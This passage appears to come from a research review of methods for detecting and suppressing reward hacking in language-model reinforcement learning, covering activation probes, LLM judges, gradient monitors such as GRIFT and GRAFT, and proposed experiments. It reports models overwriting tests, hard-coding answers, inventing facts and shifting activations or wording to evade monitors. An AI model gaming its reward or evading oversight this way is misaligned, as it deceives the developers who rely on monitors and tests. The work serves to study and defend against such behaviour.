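The most worrying case was a run in which no hacking appeared. Its probe had a low threshold and at first flagged about 60% of responses, all of them false alarms. By the end of training, the probe's recall on a stored set of real hacks had dropped from 89% to 48%, though it looked more reliable because it now flagged almost no responses. If hacking had started later, the probe would have missed about half of it.

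### Penalty or screening

For probes, screening (dropping flagged rollouts from the update) completely prevented the shift in activations, probably because a penalty pushes the model away from whatever raised the probe's score, while screening only withholds reinforcement. Hacks the probe missed still earned full reward, so hacking spread in some runs. For judges, screening had no advantage over a penalty.

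Screening can fail even with perfect labels. When Wong and colleagues used the true labels to remove every successful hack from training, hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. They count a response as a hack only if it overwrites the test function and fails the real tests. Responses that overwrote the function but solved the problem anyway therefore stayed in training and earned full reward. The model kept learning to overwrite the tests, and nothing taught it not to. The researchers' answer is to lower the threshold, which also removes many of these near-hacks.

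A penalty of half the reward for passing the tests did not suppress hacking at all, as the calculation predicts. Larger penalties and lower thresholds suppressed it better, but when the monitor was a probe, they also coincided with larger shifts in activations. The most extreme setting subtracted up to twice the reward for passing, in proportion to the probe's score. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped solving problems and gave only wrong answers that the probe scored as harmless.

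### Design changes that helped

Easier training problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor. In the condition above, they raise $s$, which reduces how far the monitor's recall must exceed its false positive rate. The required gap is 0.80 at the model's starting success rate of 20% on the hard problems, and 0.51 at its starting rate of 49% on the easy ones. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average on the easy set, but delay alone doesn't explain the reduction, because doubling the length of those runs barely changed the final hacking rates.

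Wong and colleagues then tried their recommendations in two other environments. In one, the model answers patients' medical questions and gets half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, it writes short biographies, and the reward gives double weight to the number of facts, which encourages it to invent them. The improved versions used lower thresholds and easier problems. They also used a stronger judge or, for probes, screening instead of a penalty.

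| Environment and monitor | Effect of the basic version on hacking | Effect of the improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | Down 22.4 points |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

Both improved medical monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss in performance. The medical probe did so only at a very low threshold, which flagged 48% of the honest responses in a separate test set. The biography probe failed because its training examples were too different from the real hacks. Its recall was 68% on those examples but only about 30% on the hacks that emerged during training. Easier problems and screening made the biography probe slightly worse, so these changes are not safe to apply without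 testing.

The successful biography judge still worked less well than fixing the reward. With the judge in place, reference articles supported 32% of the model's claims, compared with 11% for a model trained without a monitor and 49% for one trained with the facts weighted normally. A developer who discovers a loophole should therefore close it and rely on the monitor for loopholes nobody has found.

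### A low score in two very different runs

The monitor's score is the easiest number for a developer to see during training. Zhou and Tao tested whether a low score means the model has stopped hacking. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on coding problems with one visible test, which it could pass by hard-coding the expected answer. Hidden tests, which never affected the reward, showed whether it had done so.

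Training used only the monitors that had passed the earlier test on stored rollouts. This ruled out the text judge and left an activation probe and two early-answer scores. The scores are computed by cutting the model's reasoning short, making it answer at once, and measuring how often that answer matches its eventual one. One score uses five cuts and the other uses one. A high score means the model settled on its answer early, as it would when hard-coding one.

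| Monitor in the reward | Median score at the end | Hacks at the end, run by run |
|---|---:|---|
| Early answer, five cuts | 0 in all three runs | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Early answer, one cut | 0 in all three runs | 93%, 13%, 9% |
| Activation probe | Near 0 in all three runs | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| None | Not applicable | 98% |

For each early-answer monitor, the three runs differed only in their random seed. All six runs ended with a median score of zero, but hacks made up 9% to 94% of their responses. The average score was not a reliable guide to hacking either. For one monitor, the run with many hacks averaged 0.02, while the two runs with few averaged 0.13 and 0.15. Part of the reason is that the penalty applied only to responses scoring above their group's average, so it set no target for how low scores should be. Three runs per monitor are enough to show that training can end with many hacks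 or few, but not how often each happens.

The probe failed for a simpler reason. Zhou and Tao had tested it at the end of the model's code, but the training program read it after an extra question and answer appended to the response. Its output there was almost exactly zero from the first recorded step, so these runs had almost no monitoring. A developer can catch this kind of mistake by sending a few known hacks through the actual training program before the run begins.

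### Checking behaviour outside the reward

Every result in this section depends on a measurement that the model's reward did not include. OpenAI restored the original tests, and the other coding experiments ran tests that the model could not see or tamper with. Without these tests, the obfuscating agents would have looked like successes. A developer who trains against a monitor needs a similar check. A second language-model judge is a poor substitute, given how much accuracy the three unused judges lost.

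At regular checkpoints, the check should measure how often the model hacks in fresh responses and what share of those hacks the monitor still flags. The developer should also score a stored set of known hacks with the current monitor and model. In the run where the probe's recall fell from 89% to 48%, fresh responses contained no hacks, so only the stored set could reveal the drop.

If the check shows recall falling, the developer can stop and return to an earlier checkpoint. Stopping early would have suited OpenAI's agent, which for roughly the first quarter of training was more capable than the baseline without cheating more. Baker and colleagues doubt that developers will have such a reliable test for more complicated tasks, so they suggest leaving the chain of thought out of the reward.

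Behavioural tests can also miss hacks. Restoring the original tests reveals an edited test file but not a hard-coded answer, so OpenAI's cheating rate is a lower bound. Fixing loopholes can also create a mild version of the same pressure. If developers fix only the loopholes that a monitor has flagged, the ones that remain are those whose hacks it misses, and training can keep rewarding those hacks. Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this effect in their runs, but developers can check for it with little effort by reading a random sample of unflagged responses.

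## Whether a gradient monitor withstands training pressure

No published experiment appears to have trained a model for any length of time against a gradient monitor for reward hacks. The closest test of GRIFT is a single round of filtering.

### One round of filtering

Wang, Pham and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning on hackable prompts and stopped before hacking became dominant, at step 10 on maths and step 20 on code. Each model then answered every prompt in its training set. The researchers kept the responses with correct answers, selected some using GRIFT, TRACE or random sampling, and fine-tuned the model to imitate the selected responses.

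| Accuracy | Maths | Code | Logic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | Not applicable |
| Reinforcement learning continued, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Stopped model, before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned on TRACE's selection | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

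Answers on maths and code count only if they pass the counterfactual hint test, while the figure for logic is ordinary test accuracy, which includes lucky guesses.

GRIFT's selection did best on all three tasks, but the comparison with no intervention makes it look more effective than it is. On maths, a random selection scored 26 points higher than continued reinforcement learning, so most of the benefit came from stopping in time. GRIFT scored 5 points higher than the random selection, and TRACE scored 3 points higher. On the 230 logic problems, GRIFT's lead over TRACE was seven questions. The paper gives one figure per method and doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so gaps of this size could be chance. The result on code is more convincing, because GRIFT's selection was the only one that improved on the stopped model.

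The paper also reports each model's accuracy when the hint is correct. Subtracting the true accuracy from this figure leaves the correct answers that depended on the leak. On code, these made up 60% of the stopped model's correct answers. The share fell to 29% after fine-tuning on GRIFT's selection but rose to 71% with the random selection and 77% with TRACE's. On maths, the share started at 27% and ended at 19% with GRIFT's selection, 30% with the random selection and 26% with TRACE's.

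None of the models was trained on data selected by a CoT monitor, so the experiment can't show that gradients were needed. This omission matters most on code, where GRIFT helped most and GPT-5.3 largely agreed with GRIFT's split.

The experiment also didn't put GRIFT under sustained pressure. The stopped model had written all its responses before GRIFT scored any of them, so the model could not adapt. The paper doesn't report how many of the fine-tuned model's remaining hacks GRIFT could still detect.

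A hypothetical example shows why later rounds could go differently. Suppose a batch contains 100 hacks of a common style and 20 of a rarer one, and the monitor catches 90% of the common hacks but only 10% of the rare ones. Filtering leaves 10 common hacks and 18 rare ones. This removes more than three-quarters of the hacks, but raises the rare style's share of those remaining from 17% to 64%. The model is then trained to imitate this new mixture and generates the next batch.

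### Later experiments that come close

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to filter data repeatedly during reinforcement learning. It extends the method of Hu and colleagues to effects that appear in later rounds of training. In two simulated robot tasks, estimates that counted a record's influence on the data generated later predicted the effect of removing data about as well as estimates that didn't, and both did better than simple gradient inner products. RINSE, a filter built on the method, improved training in control tasks and in a task where a language model learns to be less toxic.

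RINSE suggests that repeated gradient filtering can be stable, but its filter is aligned with its reward because it drops records that seem likely to lower the agent's eventual reward. A hack monitor drops some of the rollouts with the highest reward, so training pushes the model toward hacks that the monitor misses. The comparison on the robot tasks also covered only two consecutive rounds, which is too few for a model to learn to evade the filter.

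*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) scores each rollout during training by how far its activations point in a direction associated with hacking, then reduces the advantage of rollouts that score highly. The score doesn't use gradients, so the method is related to the activation probe.

### Why a gradient might be harder to fool

The argument for gradient monitors is that a model can rewrite its reasoning without changing the computation behind its answer. For example, under a CoT monitor's penalty, the model that copied the leaked 0 in the chessboard problem could learn to replace its clumsy derivation with a smooth one, removing the evidence the monitor relied on. But the model would still have to get the 0 from the front of the prompt, and the activations that carry it would contribute to the gradient of the answer token, whatever words came before that token. To avoid using those activations,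 the model would need another way to copy the answer, and ordinary variation between rollouts may rarely produce one.

GRIFT's early lead over TRACE and the CoT monitor on maths gives this argument some support, but no monitor had influenced that model's training. The argument also assumes that GRIFT responds to the copying itself. It might respond to fluency or format instead, in which case a change of wording could be enough to evade it.

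### How training could still defeat it

A gradient monitor depends on the text because it adds up a contribution from every token the model writes. Suppose the copying and the surrounding derivation contribute perpendicular vectors of equal length. The total then has a cosine of 0.71 with the copying direction. If the model writes enough extra working to triple the derivation's contribution, the cosine falls to 0.32. The copying is unchanged, but after normalisation the fingerprint is closer to those of honest responses.

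The signal may also weaken even if the model doesn't learn to evade the monitor. As training makes a hack more likely, the factor $1-p$ shrinks the gradients of the tokens that carry it out, so a well-practised hack could produce a weaker signal than a new one.

Training also changes the weights, which changes every fingerprint. A developer could avoid this by always computing gradients with a frozen copy of the starting model. The score would then depend only on the prompt and the response, so the model being trained could lower it only by changing its response. However, the frozen copy may process the response differently from the model that wrote it.

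Another weakness of GRIFT is that its labels depend on GPT-5.3 reading 16 responses from each cluster. On maths at step 10, GPT-5.3 judged 75% of the sampled responses from the honest cluster to be non-hacks, compared with 39% from the hacking cluster. With a gap that wide, chance would reverse the labels only about 1% of the time. If the model learned to write more convincing reasoning and the 39% rose to 70%, the labels would be reversed about 30% of the time and tied another 15%. A reversal would be far worse than a gradual loss of recall, because training would penalise mostly honest responses and reward the hacks.

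Wang, Pham and colleagues point out that if someone has identified the loophole, the counterfactual hint test can label the clusters instead. For unknown loopholes, the labels still depend on a reader who may be fooled.

If the penalty succeeded in making hacks rare, K-means would still produce two groups, and training could start to penalise one style of honest work.

### What activation probes suggest

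The best available evidence comes from Wong and colleagues' work on activation probes, in which models shifted their activations under an ordinary penalty. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) also found that training against detectors that read a model's internals can produce obfuscation, though some models became honest instead. Gradients are computed partly from activations, so they would probably shift too if a model's activations during hacking moved closer to those during honest behaviour.

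The analogy is imperfect, and some differences favour GRIFT while others favour the probe. A probe keeps the boundary it learned before training, so activations only have to cross that boundary to evade it. GRIFT forms new clusters at each checkpoint, so moving all the fingerprints together would not evade it. Hacks and honest responses would have to become similar to each other, or separate along some line unrelated to hacking. GRIFT also reads five layers. The probe, however, learned from labelled examples and needs no text judge during training, while GRIFT needs one at every checkpoint. A token's gradient also shrinks as the model grows more confident, and a probe's input does not.

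GRIFT's filter is a form of screening. Like the probes used for screening, it might keep its signal but still miss some hacks, allowing hacking to spread.

### GRAFT: flags that decide which weights learn

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use gradients differently. For detection, their method, GRAFT, uses an ordinary monitor that reads the model's responses. The monitor's flags determine which weights each rollout updates, but never change the rollout's reward.

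GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two groups of new neurons to every layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Both are active while the model writes its training rollouts. An unflagged rollout updates both adapters, but a flagged one updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. If $\ell_i$ is the training loss for rollout $i$ and $N$ is the number of rollouts, the two gradients are

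$$g_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unflagged}} \nabla \ell_i, \qquad g_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{unflagged}} \nabla \ell_i + 2\sum_{\text{flagged}} \nabla \ell_i\Big)$$

The doubling makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without the doubling, the model would learn detected hacks more slowly than undetected ones, so the monitor would be acting as a penalty. GRAFT also trains the retain adapter alone on a separate set of tasks, so that it learns to work without the forget adapter. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter, which ideally removes the hacking too.

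The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic game where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model returns both its solution and the test that checks it, so it can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes. It can also remove the rule that each number may be used only once, or substitute an easier problem. The monitor caught every replaced test but none of the other hacks.

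With no intervention, the model learned to replace the test in most of its rollouts. A reward penalty eliminated this hack, but the model then removed the rule about reusing numbers in about 26% of rollouts. The monitor could not detect this second hack, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the model never cheated. With GRAFT, the model still replaced tests in up to 38% of rollouts during training. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, the model hacked in 1.6% of rollouts, compared with 4.7% before training, and its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher.

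The undetected hacks likely did not spread because GRPO compares rollouts within a group. If several rollouts already get full marks by replacing the test, removing the rule earns little or nothing extra. Ward and colleagues suggest two other mechanisms, both involving how the forget adapter affects what the retain adapter learns, but they have limited evidence for either.

They also trained a very small model in six toy environments. In one, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is and earns extra reward for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor flags all of these words except "indeed". With a penalty for flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed". Across the six environments, filtering out the flagged rollouts had much the same effect as penalising them, and the model ended up using almost only undetectable hacks.

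That result suggests that filtering repeatedly with GRIFT could be risky, depending on whether its misses have something in common that a model can learn. If the misses are random, repeated filtering might work well, as it did with the artificial monitors whose errors were random. If GRIFT mostly misses hacks that are unusually fluent, or that copy the answer only in the last line of a long derivation, filtering would favour those hacks.

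GRAFT also failed in one version of the toy arithmetic environment, where swapping which words the monitor could detect left the final model hacking about 60% of the time. When a model hacks in every rollout, GRAFT has no honest examples to learn from. Even in ordinary conditions, models trained with GRAFT often solved fewer problems than models trained with a penalty. The reinforcement-learning experiments used simple rules with deliberate blind spots as monitors, and the researchers chose environments where penalties fail, so the 26% shows only that such a result is possible, not how often to expect it.

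### Could gradients supply the flags?

A gradient monitor could in principle decide which rollouts GRAFT sends to the forget adapter. It would need to be precise, because whatever the model learns from a wrongly flagged rollout is lost when that adapter is removed. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a small test in the coding environment where Qwen3-4B can overwrite its tests. The test used pairs of cheating and clean solutions to find a hack direction in the gradient, then classified new rollouts by how well they matched it. It scored the classifications with a version of F1 that weights precision more than recall.

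| Source of the gradient direction | Score |
|---|---:|
| Pairs written by hand | 0.19 |
| Pairs written by the model | 0.44 |
| Pairs about vampires and werewolves | 0.37 |
| True labels of real rollouts | 0.57 |

The vampire direction is a placebo and should be unrelated to cheating, yet it outperformed the handwritten pairs. Even a direction fitted to the true labels was a weak classifier, which suggests that one direction can't capture the difference.

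The placebo had already exposed a flaw in an easier version of the experiment, where using the vampire direction to decide which weights to update reduced hacking in the final model to zero, compared with 32% without it. To speed up learning, that version injected ready-made hacks into each batch, while the model wrote all the other rollouts itself. Almost any meaningful direction could separate the two sources. These results don't carry over directly to GRIFT, because it uses clusters instead of a single direction and its test responses all came from the model being monitored. But any experiment that trains against gradients should include a placebo.

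### Restricting the update without flagging anything

Two other methods use gradients to discourage hacking without deciding which responses are hacks. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, first fine-tune a model briefly on clean data and find the main directions in which its weights change. During reinforcement learning, they replace the gradient $G$ of each weight matrix with

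$$G' = U\Lambda U^\top G$$

where the columns of $U$ are the $K$ strongest of the clean directions and $\Lambda$ weights them by strength. This "trusted-direction projection" discards any part of the update that points elsewhere.

The projection method was tested on the same maths task with disguised answers that GRIFT used. After two passes through the training data, ordinary training gave a true reward of zero, while projection onto five trusted directions gave 0.529. These results may have been measured at a favourable point, because the batch settings imply that two passes take about 190 steps, and the paper describes the five-direction version as unhacked only until step 200. Using a single direction delayed hacking beyond 400 steps but gave the model less freedom to learn. The method also needs clean data, and it would not block a hack that lies within the trusted directions.

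*Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises large gradients, which steers training towards flat regions, where a small change in the weights barely affects the result. The paper argues that reward models are more accurate in these regions, and reports that the method stopped a model from exploiting a language-model judge on maths tasks. When Deng and colleagues tested the method on the leaked answers, it only delayed the collapse, with a true reward of 0.39 after one pass and zero after two. The method may be unsuited to leaks, since the checker already judges the final answer correctly.

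Neither method uses a monitor's verdict in training. A developer could therefore use one of them to reduce hacking and keep a separate monitor for auditing, without rewarding the model for evading that monitor.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train models against a gradient monitor and measure whether it can still detect their hacks. The leaked-answer maths task suits this well, because its hacks are implicit and the counterfactual hint test can label them without reading the reasoning. The 400 training steps and ten seeds of Wong and colleagues are a reasonable model for the scale. These are the conditions to compare:

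| Condition | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| No monitor | Shows how much the model hacks if nothing stops it |
| Loophole removed | Shows how well an honest model could do |
| CoT monitor, penalty | Gives the text baseline, using the same judge that labels GRIFT's clusters |
| GRIFT, penalty | Puts a gradient score in the reward |
| GRIFT, screening | Tests repeated filtering |
| GRIFT, penalty, clusters labelled by the hint test | Shows whether the text judge is the weak point |
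| GRIFT, penalty, gradients from the frozen starting model | Shows whether the changing weights are the weak point |
| Penalty with random errors, at GRIFT's starting recall and FPR | Separates learned evasion from ordinary inaccuracy |
| Penalty from a placebo gradient direction | Shows whether any gradient split would have the same effect |

The penalty has to be large enough that honest work has a higher expected reward than hacking at the start of training. If GRIFT begins with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, then by the earlier formula the penalty must be at least 0.93 times the reward for a correct answer. With a smaller penalty, hacking would persist even if the model never learned to evade the monitor.

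Every 25 steps or so, the experimenters should measure recall at a fixed 5% FPR. This requires honest responses from the current model, which may be scarce if it hacks most of the time. Prompts with a wrong hint can supply them, because an answer that is right despite the hint can't have been copied from it. The hint test should then label fresh responses to problems outside the training set, with several repeats per problem, and its results should never affect the reward. (In the condition where the hint test labels GRIFT's clusters, those labels should come from a separate set of responses.)

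As with text monitors, recall also needs to be measured on a stored set of hacks, and the unmonitored runs can supply that set. Scoring each response with both the starting and current weights would show whether a drop in recall comes from new text or from changed gradients.

The gradient monitor would have withstood the pressure if, in at least eight of the ten seeds, hacking stayed low on the hint test and recall fell by less than, say, 10 points on both the fresh and the stored hacks. The case would be stronger if the CoT monitor's recall collapsed under the same conditions. If recall halved in most seeds while the hint test kept finding hacks, the argument for resistance would be wrong, at least for GRIFT. If hacking disappeared but recall on the stored hacks fell, the training would count as successful but would have damaged the monitor. If hacking continued and recall held steady, the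 penalty was probably too weak.

Ten seeds per monitor are enough to detect only large differences. If nine of ten runs ended in hacking with one monitor and three of ten with another, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance ($p \approx 0.02$), but a difference of eight to four plausibly could be ($p \approx 0.17$).

The compute required looks manageable. If GRIFT's reported 2.82 minutes covers all 230 logic puzzles, fingerprinting a batch of 256 similar rollouts takes about 3 minutes, or 21 hours over 400 steps. The judge would read 12,800 responses per run to label the clusters, while a CoT monitor that reads every response would read 102,400.

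Researchers could first run a test that needs much less compute. They could take hacks that GRIFT already detects, have another model rewrite the reasoning while keeping the final answer, and compute the fingerprints again. If rewriting alone moves many of the hacks into the honest group, there is little reason to expect GRIFT to keep working when a model is trained against it. If the scores barely change, the full experiment is still necessary, because training would produce far more variations than any set of rewrites and would reinforce the ones that evade detection.
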